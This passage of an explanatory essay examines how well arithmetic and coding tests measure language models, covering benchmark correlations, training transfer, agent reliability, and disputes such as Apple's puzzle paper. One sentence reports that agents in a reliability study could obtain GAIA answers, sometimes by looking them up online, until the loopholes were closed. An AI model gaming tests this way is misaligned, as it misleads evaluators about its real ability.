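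Giving a model more room to reason doesn't always help, even though it is the obvious remedy when the model had to answer at once. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, gave reasoning models puzzles based on a well-known non-verbal intelligence test. OpenAI's o3-mini got 86.6 percent of the standard puzzles right. On a harder set it got only 17.0 percent, close to chance, although it wrote 3.4 times as much reasoning. The harder puzzles had longer rules, larger ranges of values and simulated uncertainty about what the picture showed. It isn't clear which of these caused the drop, but a shortage of written reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

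The tester could change the format by adding commas to the numbers, putting the sum in a story, or using another number base. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested GPT-4 and other models of the time on addition in base 9, which has no digit 9, so 27 + 62 = 100. A general procedure for addition should carry over to the new base. Across a range of such altered tasks, the models mostly did better than chance but worse than on the familiar versions, so their skill seemed to depend partly on the usual conditions. A new format can also be difficult in itself, so a tester should first check that the model understands it, for example by asking what comes after 8 in base 9. Lewis and Mitchell did a similar check with their alphabets.

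Scores on longer sums are informative only when compared with a prediction. If a model gets 98 percent of eight-digit sums right and its error rate per column stays the same, it should get about 96 percent right at 16 digits, 92 percent at 32 and 85 percent at 64. Scores near these figures suggest occasional slips. If accuracy dropped to 10 percent at 32 digits, slips at the old rate couldn't explain it. The model might have a method that works only for short numbers, or it might lose its place in long ones. The tester would have to read the answers to find out which.

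A model's answers can also show whether it has the suspected bug. In 146 + 262 = 408, the tens column adds up to exactly 10, with no carry from the ones column. A model with the bug would answer 308 and make the same mistake in every sum like it. If a model gets 95 percent of these sums right, it doesn't have the bug.

Millière and Rathkopf think the most direct way to find out whether an auxiliary factor caused a wrong answer is to look inside the model. Usually only the company that made the model can do this, unless the model is open. Researchers who find the right carry somewhere in the network also need to show that changing it changes the answer, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

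The six results needn't all support the same conclusion. Suppose the model gets the sum wrong in 12 of 20 attempts when it answers directly, but right in all 20 when it writes out the columns. It can add with written working, but it can't do this sum reliably without it.

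## Whether arithmetic and code scores track other abilities

Suppose further tests confirm that a model is bad at long sums. A law firm that wants a model to summarise contracts may not care, unless models that add badly also tend to summarise badly. If they do, an addition test could be a cheap proxy for a summarising test that lawyers would have to mark by hand.

A good proxy ranks models in roughly the same order as broader tests would. It has to do this for models of the same generation, because those are the ones people choose between, and the difference between GPT-3 and a 2026 model is obvious without an addition test. The scores also have to differ, because if every model can call a calculator and gets every sum right, the test can't rank them.

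Researchers often measure how well two rankings agree with Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 when the orders are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For *n* models, where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

An addition test could rank six models, two each from 2020, 2023 and 2026, in the right order by year but swap the two models within each year. Every model would then be one place out, so Σ*d*² would be 6 and the rank correlation would be 0.83. Despite this high correlation, a buyer who used the test to choose between two models from the same year would always pick the worse one.

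### What a mathematics test measures

A ranking also means little unless the test measures what its name suggests, which psychologists call construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define it as how well a score supports claims about what the testers care about. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4 percent of the benchmark papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

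Bean and colleagues use GSM8K as their worked example. It is a widely used set of school word problems that its creators described as a probe of informal reasoning. A model can fail one of these problems because it misread the text, reasoned badly or made an arithmetic error. The creators gave their own model a calculator to avoid arithmetic errors, but other testers may not. Bean and colleagues would let every model answer with an expression such as `127*82 - 1250` and have the scoring software calculate the result. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics problems, but are less sure how well it measures logical reasoning in general.

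Harder mathematics tests often involve even less calculation. The AIME, an American school competition that developers use as a benchmark, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that results on such problems wouldn't predict how a model does with larger numbers. The mathematics scores in the studies below therefore mostly measure problem solving, and a model could score well while often getting 40-digit sums wrong.

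### Most scores rise together

Language models' scores on one benchmark correlate surprisingly well with their scores on nearly all others, as we would expect if the benchmarks were proxies for general ability. A valid test of arithmetic should correlate strongly with other arithmetic tests and much less with tests of anything else.

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Coding and mathematics tests therefore apparently rank models in a similar order. But where Epoch AI describes its method, it gives the number of benchmarks as 15 and reverses the last two figures, so the gap between them is weak evidence that category matters.

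Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. With so few, two unrelated tests would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12 percent of the time. Chance is unlikely to explain the high median across so many pairs, but it could easily explain a high correlation in any one pair.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for the pattern behind these correlations. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then finds further sums that capture what is left. The first sum captured about half of the variation. It gave similar positive weights to tests of very different things, including 0.30 to difficult science questions, 0.29 to a programming test and 0.28 to practice problems for the AIME. Epoch AI had filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, which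 may have made the tests look more alike than they are.

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found an even stronger general factor. This single dimension accounted for 75 percent of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten popular benchmarks. Every benchmark correlated with the factor at above 0.76, so the factor accounted for at least 58 percent of the variation in each.

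Haznitrama and colleagues take this as a sign that popular benchmarks largely measure the same thing and may miss other abilities. They gave ten models picture puzzles that require completing a pattern, and scores on these correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few to show that the two are unrelated, but a general factor covers only the kinds of test used to calculate it.

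### One ability, or many trained at once

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant dimension. In what it calls the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In what it calls the contingent world, a model has many abilities that each take separate work to improve, but scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers work on every one.

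In the deep world, poor arithmetic in a new model would suggest that its other abilities were weak too, but in the contingent world it might only mean that the developer had put less effort into arithmetic. If the developer then fixed the problem, the score would rise without anything else improving, and the test would stop being a useful proxy for other abilities.

Some AI systems have been good at only one task, while others have been good at many. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models, which had only learned to predict text, beat specialised systems at a wide range of language tasks.

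Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in a weaker component of the scores, which contrasts tasks in which a model acts as an agent, such as operating a computer, with tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI calls this component "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's, while the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI's. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and this hadn't also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. However, the component was only just distinguishable from noise, and Epoch AI doesn't treat it as strong evidence.

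That analysis dates from the release of Gemini 3 in late 2025. A year later, Claude helped produce the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified. Anthropic could have achieved this by raising a general ability or by training its models on mathematics, and the scores would look the same either way.

Epoch AI suggests a better test, which is to measure a skill that models are unlikely to have been trained on and see whether the scores follow the general dimension. It's hard to know what a model has been trained on, but counting rows of identical symbols, as Dai and Fan had models do, seems a reasonable candidate. Models have improved very little at counting while their scores on most benchmarks have risen sharply, which fits the contingent world better.

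Coding may also be more separate than the correlations suggest. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (Wu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) studied 32 models and 89 benchmarks. Scores on almost all the benchmarks correlated highly, but partly because of factors such as whether questions were multiple-choice or true-false. The researchers therefore looked for words in ordinary text whose predictability to a model was a good guide to its score on a given benchmark. On this measure, two benchmarks overlap if the same kinds of text are a good guide to scores on both. Logic, mathematics and language overlapped considerably, while coding was the most isolated. The researchers chose the words from billions of candidates to fit just 32 models, so some of the matches could be accidental.

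### Models of the same generation

Comparing models from different years mostly shows that newer ones are better. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's task lengths, which cover models from a 2019 version of GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would put models that far apart in the same order.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one component accounted for 90 percent of the variation in 19 models' scores on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and code. To try to remove the effect of time, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each test's scores against release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. The leading component still accounted for 77 percent of the remaining variation. So a model that scores above the trend for its release date on one of these tests usually does so on the others.

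After this adjustment, the strongest correlation, 0.90, was between GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. The weakest, 0.47, was between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. With 19 models, the true value of the weakest correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from just above zero to about 0.75. Even so, scores on school word problems appear to predict performance in simple programming better than in advanced science.

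Krakauer also reports a correlation of just 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge, and suggests that the two abilities are nearly independent. But a pair of tests needed only five models with scores on both to be included. If this pair had five, the data would be compatible with any true correlation between about −0.87 and 0.89. MMLU-Pro is also fairly recent, so the models with scores on both tests are probably recent ones that do very well on HumanEval. Their HumanEval scores would then vary too little to correlate strongly with their MMLU-Pro scores.

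The "fall" in Krakauer's title is a drop in the leading component's share on four tests, from 92 percent among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64 percent among models released after September 2024. The later group has only four models, which Krakauer admits is too few to confirm a change. Four unrelated tests taken by four models would, on average, give a leading component of about 60 percent. Krakauer also removes the leading component from the five-test data and finds that the remaining correlations are mostly negative, averaging −0.24. He interprets this as specialisation hidden by the general factor. But when five tests contribute almost equally to a component, removing it forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25, whatever the tests measure.

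Adjusting for release date doesn't remove the effect of model size, because developers often release a large model and a small one together, and the large one is usually better at nearly everything. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed results from a public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor seemed to be a proxy for model size. The factor disappeared when Kearns included size separately in the analysis. Buyers already know that a large model will probably beat a small one, and a general factor of this kind doesn't help them choose between two large models.

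Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide more direct evidence about differences between leading models. They gave each model a single capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The formula predicted most scores well, but Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Someone who judged these models by code alone would have overestimated Claude's ability with images and underestimated Gemini's.

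Ho and colleagues also tested how well different scores predict METR's task lengths for models left out of the fitting. The combined capability score explained 85 percent of the variation, while the median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 62 percent. SWE-bench Verified predicted worse than guessing the average task length for every model, even though METR's tasks are also largely software tasks. This is a good reason not to rely on a single coding test, but it doesn't show that coding tests in general are poor predictors, because few models had both scores and SWE-bench Verified has known faults. Newer coding tests can also differ in how far they separate models of the same generation. For example, six models scored similarly on FrontierCode 1.1 but spread out on version 2.0.

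### Whether training on code or mathematics carries over

To judge whether success at mathematics or code is evidence of general strength, it helps to know whether training on those subjects improves other abilities. Correlations can't settle this, because developers change many things at once from one model to the next, but an experiment can change the training data alone.

Many developers believe code teaches a model to reason. Two earlier studies, by Ma and colleagues and by Aryabumi and colleagues, supported this, and the second found that results were best when about a quarter of the training text was code. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the "code" in such studies included a lot of explanatory text. They assembled about 10 trillion tokens of training data and separated programs, stripped of comments and instructions,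 from material that mixes code with language, such as a worked problem in finance. They trained models from scratch with and without the pure programs, keeping the mixed material in both.

Including pure code in the training data made the models much better at programming but lowered their results on mathematics benchmarks by 14.38 percent overall. The loss was mainly on hard problems, with little effect on GSM8K. In a parallel experiment, including mathematics data improved results in competitive programming by up to 37.11 percent but lowered results on tests of reasoning about code by as much as 17.30 percent. Training on mathematics or programming can therefore raise or lower scores in the other, even though the two seem closely related.

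The model without code may have been better at mathematics simply because it had seen more mathematics. Zhao and colleagues kept the total amount of training the same, so when they removed the code they used more of everything else, including mathematics. If code made up a fifth of the data, for example, removing it would leave room for 25 percent more of every other subject. For a developer with a fixed amount of training to allocate, the experiment shows that pure code benefits mathematics less than the text it displaces, but it doesn't show that learning to program damages a model's mathematics.

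Zhao and colleagues attribute the benefits others had found to step-by-step reasoning in text, whether or not the text contains code. When they increased the share of highly structured examples without changing the amount of mathematics data, results on difficult mathematics improved substantially and programming results dropped by only about 1 percent. If they are right, practice in working through a problem is what carries over between subjects, and a model could get it from many kinds of text.

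The study covers only the stage at which a model learns from existing text. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and code comes from a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the high-reward attempts more likely. This works best when grading is quick, cheap and correct. A program can grade a sum or a piece of code that way, but nobody has an equally good check for a contract summary. Having a lawyer grade each one is slow and expensive, and a language model may reward a summary that sounds right but leaves out an important clause.

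Developers can therefore give a model far more reliable practice in mathematics and code than in most other work. Its scores in those subjects are likely to overstate its other abilities unless the practice carries over very well to other tasks. Epoch AI notes that developers are investing heavily in similar practice environments for particular industries. This suggests that they don't expect mathematics and code to be enough, though Epoch AI says the practice could still carry over well.

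### Accuracy and reliability

Even a model that succeeds at many kinds of task may not do so dependably. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton University study, tested agents based on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires things like browsing the web and reading files, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which they act as customer service staff for an airline. (The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but 24 of them contained errors.)

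The researchers ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed data formats, made tools fail at random, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was in its work. They averaged scores for consistency, robustness and predictability to get overall reliability. They scored safety separately so that the average wouldn't hide a rare disaster.

Part of the consistency score depends on whether repeated runs have the same outcome. An agent that succeeds in a share *p* of its runs at a task gets (2*p* − 1)² for that task. Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. The researchers wanted a measure that wouldn't rise automatically with accuracy, so five failures also give 1, and consistent failure counts towards what they call "reliability".

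Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily and reliability rose only a little. τ-bench showed moderate gains and GAIA hardly any. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the scores for each agent, including these three:

| Agent | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
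| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Most reliable | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

Accuracy improves more than reliability, but the difference is smaller than it looks. Reliability scores have less room to rise, since an agent that fails five tasks in six already scores 0.69. From the least to the most accurate agent, the failure rate falls by about three quarters, while the gap to perfect reliability falls by about half.

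Most of that improvement comes from predictability, a score that partly measures accuracy. An agent that always claimed complete confidence would get a predictability score exactly equal to its accuracy. The most accurate agent is close to this, with a predictability score of 0.81 and an accuracy of 80.0 percent. Its confidence was higher on a task it had done correctly than on one it had got wrong only 54 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent. Consistency, which depends less on accuracy, differs by just 0.05 between the least and the most accurate agent.

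Accuracy is still a fair guide to how these agents rank on reliability. In the tracker's scores, the rank correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is 0.88 across all 15 agents and about 0.4 among the six most reliable. Six is a small sample, but the drop is what we would expect from the example with swapped pairs, where a score separates strong models from weak ones but helps much less in choosing among the strong ones.

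Rabanser and colleagues argue that current agents need a separate measure of reliability, though they accept that an agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent and wouldn't need one. Suppose two agents each complete 80 percent of their tasks. If one always fails the same tasks, its owner can hand those tasks to a person, but if the other fails different tasks each time, its owner has to check everything. *Humanity's First Exam* found a similar gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time on much easier questions.

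The most common safety violation in the airline tasks was a wrong charge or refund, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of precise numerical reasoning. But an agent can also refund the wrong amount because it misunderstood the airline's rules, so these mistakes aren't necessarily arithmetic errors. The violations were also identified by a language model, GPT-4o, which can make mistakes.

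The study used only two benchmarks, a narrow sample of what agents do, and one set of supporting software for each. The researchers have also had to correct two problems. An early version gave a task zero for outcome consistency unless all five runs agreed, which made the agents look more erratic than they were. Agents could also access the answers to GAIA tasks, in some cases by looking them up online, until the researchers closed the loopholes. The general trend held after these corrections and the addition of newer models. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

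Reliability may still be improving fast enough, even though it is improving more slowly than accuracy. In *New Paper*, an article about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan calculate that agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years if reliability kept rising at a constant rate. They don't expect this, because they think going from 90 to 99 percent is about as hard as going from 99 to 99.9. For unsupervised agents whose mistakes would have serious consequences, they estimate that accuracy would have to reach 99.9 to 99.999 percent before unpredictable failures stopped mattering.

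## How persistent errors have been used in claims about limits

People who post a chatbot's mistake usually do so to make a point. Someone who shared a screenshot in 2024 of a chatbot finding two r's in "strawberry" might have meant that the chatbot was wrong, that language models can't spell, or that the companies building them had chosen an approach that could not lead to much more progress. These claims require very different amounts of evidence.

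### From one wrong answer to a limit

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This model gets this question wrong now | The exact question, model and settings, preferably with repeated attempts |
| Current models get such questions wrong without tools | Many new questions and several models, with tools switched off |
| More scale won't fix the error | Results that stay flat as models and their training data grow, and a reason to expect them to stay flat |
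| Models don't understand the task | Failures that remain after testers remove auxiliary factors, or direct evidence about the models' method |
| Models are unfit for a certain use | The error rate in that work, with its usual tools and checks, and the cost of an error |

The claim in each row is stronger than the one above it, up to and including the claim about understanding. Whether a system is fit for a particular use is a separate question. A pocket calculator understands nothing but is fit for adding up a restaurant bill, while an accountant who understands addition is unfit to add up a bank's daily transactions by hand.

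The claim about scale is the hardest to support because it concerns models that don't exist yet. In *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, Lawrence Chan (2025) says that anyone who announces a fundamental limit should have a strong empirical trend or a mathematical result that applies to real models. They should also explain why the limit matters for the things models already do well, such as writing code, and why they expect it to survive researchers' efforts to remove it.

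Chan traces such announcements back to the 1960s, when Minsky and Papert showed that a network with a single layer can't compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A proof like this sets a limit only for the kind of model it describes, and networks with more layers can compute "exclusive or".

### Marcus on multiplication

In October 2023 a user on X told Gary Marcus that transformers can multiply, citing the paper *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator*. The paper reported that MathGLM, a two-billion-parameter model trained on 50 million arithmetic examples, got 85.16 percent of five-digit multiplications right, compared with 5.43 percent for ChatGPT. Marcus (2023) replied in *Math is hard* that any pocket calculator would get 100 percent and that multiplication gives "no partial credit for coming close".

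MathGLM's accuracy fell as the numbers grew and the training examples covered less of the range. Marcus took this to mean that the model was generalising from similar examples and had never found the rule for multiplying. He then went much further, concluding that no amount of data would produce the rule, since even a huge supply of relevant examples hadn't, and that nobody should trust a language model working alone. He thought some kind of hybrid might well work.

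The argument is much older than language models. In the early 1990s, Gary Marcus and Steven Pinker argued that children learn irregular past tenses, such as "sang", by their similarity to other verbs, but form regular ones with an abstract rule that works for any verb. They thought the neural networks of the time could learn only by similarity.

The MathGLM results are good evidence that this model was unreliable at multiplication, but much weaker evidence about its method, because a model that followed the right procedure with occasional slips would also do worse on longer numbers. One small comparison supported Marcus's claim about scale. A version of MathGLM with a quarter as many parameters scored 83.45 percent, so the larger model made only about a tenth fewer mistakes. But both versions had the same kind of training, and a different kind might have helped more than extra size.

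Later results went against the claim about scale, or at least the idea that progress had stopped. By June 2026, three models had computed every product correctly in the informal *LLM Mental Math* test. Bai and colleagues' small network also learned four-digit multiplication once they changed what its training rewarded.

Marcus's point about partial credit holds, and so does his practical advice, because models working alone still get long arithmetic problems wrong often enough that a calculator is the better choice. But errors in multiplication aren't enough to support his warning against ever trusting a model on its own. Supporting that warning would require evidence about the other tasks people might trust a model with.

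### The r's in "strawberry"

In *Jagged Intelligence* (July 2024), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy collected some of the simple mistakes people were sharing at the time. Leading models answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9, made senseless moves at tic-tac-toe, and miscounted letters, as when ChatGPT-4o counted two r's in "barrier" instead of three. Karpathy claimed only that models that solve complex mathematical problems also struggle with some "very dumb problems".

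Counting the r's in "strawberry" became the most famous case. *Jagged Intelligence*, an entry on a wiki of transcripts, says that models kept answering two "for a long time" and attributes the error to tokens, since the model receives something like "str" and "awberry" instead of letters.

That can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT's voice mode spelled out "seventeen" letter by letter and still found only three e's. The wrong answers for "strawberry", "barrier" and "seventeen" are all what we'd get by counting a double letter once, but three examples that became popular because they were funny can't establish a general pattern. It would be easy to test for one by comparing such words with words like "banana", whose repeated letters are never adjacent.

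A correct answer to a famous question is equally weak evidence of improvement. Once it is widely known that "strawberry" has three r's, the answer appears often in the text that later models train on, and a developer can also correct that one example by hand. To distinguish a general improvement from such a repair, a tester could ask about "strawbery" and "strawberrry", which have two and four r's. A model that has learned only the famous answer will answer three both times. A better test would use hundreds of random strings and report the share of correct counts.

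Letter-counting errors from 2024 showed only that certain models, without tools, miscounted the letters in certain words. Dai and Fan did show that a wider weakness in counting was persistent, but they had to test 205 models to do so.

### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025 researchers at Apple made a much more systematic case. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted to know how reasoning models cope as a problem gets harder while its logic stays the same. Ordinary mathematics benchmarks don't allow this, and models may have seen their questions in training. The researchers chose four puzzles that they could make larger at will:

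| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Where reasoning models collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Make *n* red and *n* blue checkers change sides along a row with one empty space | (*n* + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Take *n* actors and their agents across a river, never leaving an actor with another agent unless their own is there | Grows roughly in line with *n* | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
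| Blocks World | Rearrange two stacks of *n* blocks in total into one stack in a given order | Grows roughly in line with *n* | About 30 blocks |

"The Illusion of Thinking" mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size without tools, and Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked every move. A solution didn't have to be the shortest, but a single illegal move made it wrong.

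On small puzzles, models without reasoning did as well as or better than reasoning models. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles. On large ones, accuracy fell to about zero for both kinds of model, which the researchers called a collapse. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.

Shojaee and colleagues were most surprised that models given a solution method in the prompt still failed at about the same puzzle size. They had expected following a method to be much easier than finding one. For the Tower of Hanoi, the models very likely knew the method already. For Checker Jumping, the supplied method was to try each possible move and backtrack from dead ends. A model following it without running code might have to work through many failed attempts to find 24 good moves, so it still had to search for a solution rather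 than just carry out given steps.

"The Illusion of Thinking" concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". It acknowledged that its four puzzles cover only a small part of reasoning.

### A joke with a good point in it

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days. It objected that the Tower of Hanoi solutions were too long for the models' output limits, that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution, and that models did very well when asked for a program instead of a list of moves. The listed author "C. Opus" was Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, which had helped write the text.

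The comment's calculation about output limits is wrong. It assumes that a model writes out the whole list of moves at every step, so that *n* disks need about 5(2ⁿ − 1)² tokens. In its prompt, Apple asked for the list only in the final answer and whenever the model explored a possible solution. At the comment's own rate of five tokens per move, the list for eight disks takes about 1,300 tokens, so 50 copies would fit within a 64,000-token limit. The comment also misapplied its own formula, which gives a limit of six disks for Claude and DeepSeek-R1, not the seven or eight it reported. Its reference to Apple's paper carried the identification number of a paper on DeepSeek-R1.

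The human author, Alex Lawsen, had not expected people to take it seriously. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him as saying it was "obvious satire" that readers couldn't tell from real submissions. The Decoder also reported that he described it as a joke filled with errors.

By then other writers were citing the joke paper. Economist Writing Every Day's *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (2025) reproduces the abstract of a third paper with "Illusion of" in its title, which calls the joke paper a "compelling critique". Marcus, who was in the opposite camp, used the errors and the confession to dismiss the joke paper in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*.

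Whatever Lawsen intended, the comment was right about River Crossing. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three people, and Apple had marked the models as failing these impossible puzzles. Chan independently made the same objection in a post written the day after the comment's date.

Chan also repeated part of the Tower of Hanoi test and read the answers. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would say that the task needed too many tokens, give the correct algorithm, and then write out a wrong solution without any reasoning. This behavior explains the shorter chains of thought better than a fundamental limit does. It could also explain why, in Apple's data, Claude sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten, since we'd expect earlier mistakes if the model had stopped working out the moves beforehand.

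Opus and Lawsen asked for a short program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks and reported very high accuracy, though they admitted to having run too few trials. This result is less decisive than it looks because many textbooks contain such a program. Writing it does show that the model knows the method, or at least remembers it, so ignorance of the method didn't cause the wrong lists.

### Apple's reply

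Shojaee and colleagues answered their critics in a revised version of their paper. They dropped River Crossing with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks, where output limits could matter. They pointed out that the models had already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves. On the Tower of Hanoi, the first mistake usually came early, around move 40 or 50 of 255 for eight disks, long before the model could have reached its output limit.

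Some critics had blamed the collapse on sampling. A model normally picks each token partly at random, so a long list gives it many chances to pick a bad one. The researchers therefore ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable token. Its performance still collapsed, and it now failed at eight disks, which it had solved in 18.2 percent of attempts with sampling.

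This rules out random choice as the main cause, but not accumulating errors, because a model's most probable token can also be wrong. The 25 attempts also provide about as much evidence as one, because the starting position for a given number of disks is always the same and a model at temperature zero should give nearly the same answer every time.

Slips at a constant rate would in fact look much like Apple's collapse. If DeepSeek-R1 solves 18.2 percent of eight-disk puzzles, and each of the 255 moves is equally risky, it makes a mistake on about 0.7 percent of moves. The same rate predicts the following:

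| Disks | Moves | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
| 6 | 63 | 66% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle doubles the number of moves, so a model's success rate seems to collapse even if the model is no worse at any single move. With nine disks, such a model would fail all 25 attempts more than 40 percent of the time.

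Slips this rare can't explain the failures on River Crossing, where the models typically went wrong around the fourth move. This short puzzle is therefore better evidence of trouble with reasoning than the famous long one. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few worked examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs. If so, the models relied more on familiar solutions than on the rules in the prompt, which is close to what Marcus had argued about multiplication.

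They also defended the ban on tools by comparing it to a teacher setting an integration problem. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method, so software would defeat the purpose. That is a fair reason to test models without tools. They then asked how a model that can't carry out steps reliably could be expected to write complex code. Models still make slips, but they have since written a great deal of complex code, partly because they can run it and correct it.

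### The same puzzles with another model

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (September 2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues gave two of the puzzles to Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep output limits from affecting the results, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. In ten trials at each size, the model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble with as few as four disks, often making legal moves back and forth without progress.

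Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the failures were partly due to "cognition limitations". Their experiment is evidence against output limits as the explanation, but the model still had to get all 255 moves right, so slips could still have spoiled its solutions. The aimless dialogues are better evidence of a planning problem, because those models made legal moves and still failed.

The results for River Crossing were very different. When the researchers used only puzzles that have a solution, Gemini could reliably take 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four people. The solution takes 197 crossings but is simple, because one pair can stay in the boat and fetch the others one pair at a time. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work.

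The models Apple tested failed on this puzzle even with three pairs and a boat for two, which is solvable, so the researchers go too far when they say that Apple's bad results were due to the impossible versions. Gemini, a newer model from another company, solved such puzzles easily. It had evidently overcome a failure that Apple's paper had offered, only months earlier, as a sign of a fundamental barrier.

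The evidence supports only a narrow version of Apple's claim, that several reasoning models of early 2025, without tools, couldn't write flawless solutions beyond a certain size. The paper didn't follow models over time or give a theoretical reason why the failures would continue, so it had little support for a barrier. GPT-5, released that August, could keep a running total over more than 2,000 words in Sinha and colleagues' tests. Chan conceded in June 2025 that no model could write out the 32,767 moves for 15 disks, and this may still be true of models without tools. Few people could write them out either, and Chan would use a script to do it.

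### How a result grows as it spreads

Marcus presented Apple's results to newspaper readers in an opinion column, *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*. A child can solve the Tower of Hanoi with three disks, which takes seven moves. The models could too, and Claude was nearly perfect with five disks. The models broke down when the puzzle required around 255 moves without an error, which children can't do either. The column also described the paper as "all but eviscerating" the idea that language models reason reliably, whereas Apple wrote that they "may be" meeting barriers.

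People have overstated both what models can do and what they can't. Marcus rightly complained that the title *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator* exaggerated the ability of a model that got one in seven five-digit products wrong. But in his own subtitle, he made a claim about any amount of training data based on one family of models.

Researchers also build formal tests around simple mistakes. Willison (2025), in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, saw Apple's puzzles as a more thorough version of the trick questions people were already sharing. Salesforce's *Jagged Intelligence* introduced a public benchmark of simple problems that high-school students can solve but leading models sometimes can't. A benchmark that reuses famous examples partly measures whether a model has read about them, so it is safer to write new questions, as Kelly and colleagues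 did for *Humanity's First Exam*.

A collection of model errors can show that a weakness is real, but not how common it is. When reports that "models still fail at simple questions" appear every few months, the questions are often new and models can now answer the old ones, though readers may assume the questions haven't changed.

### Jagged capabilities

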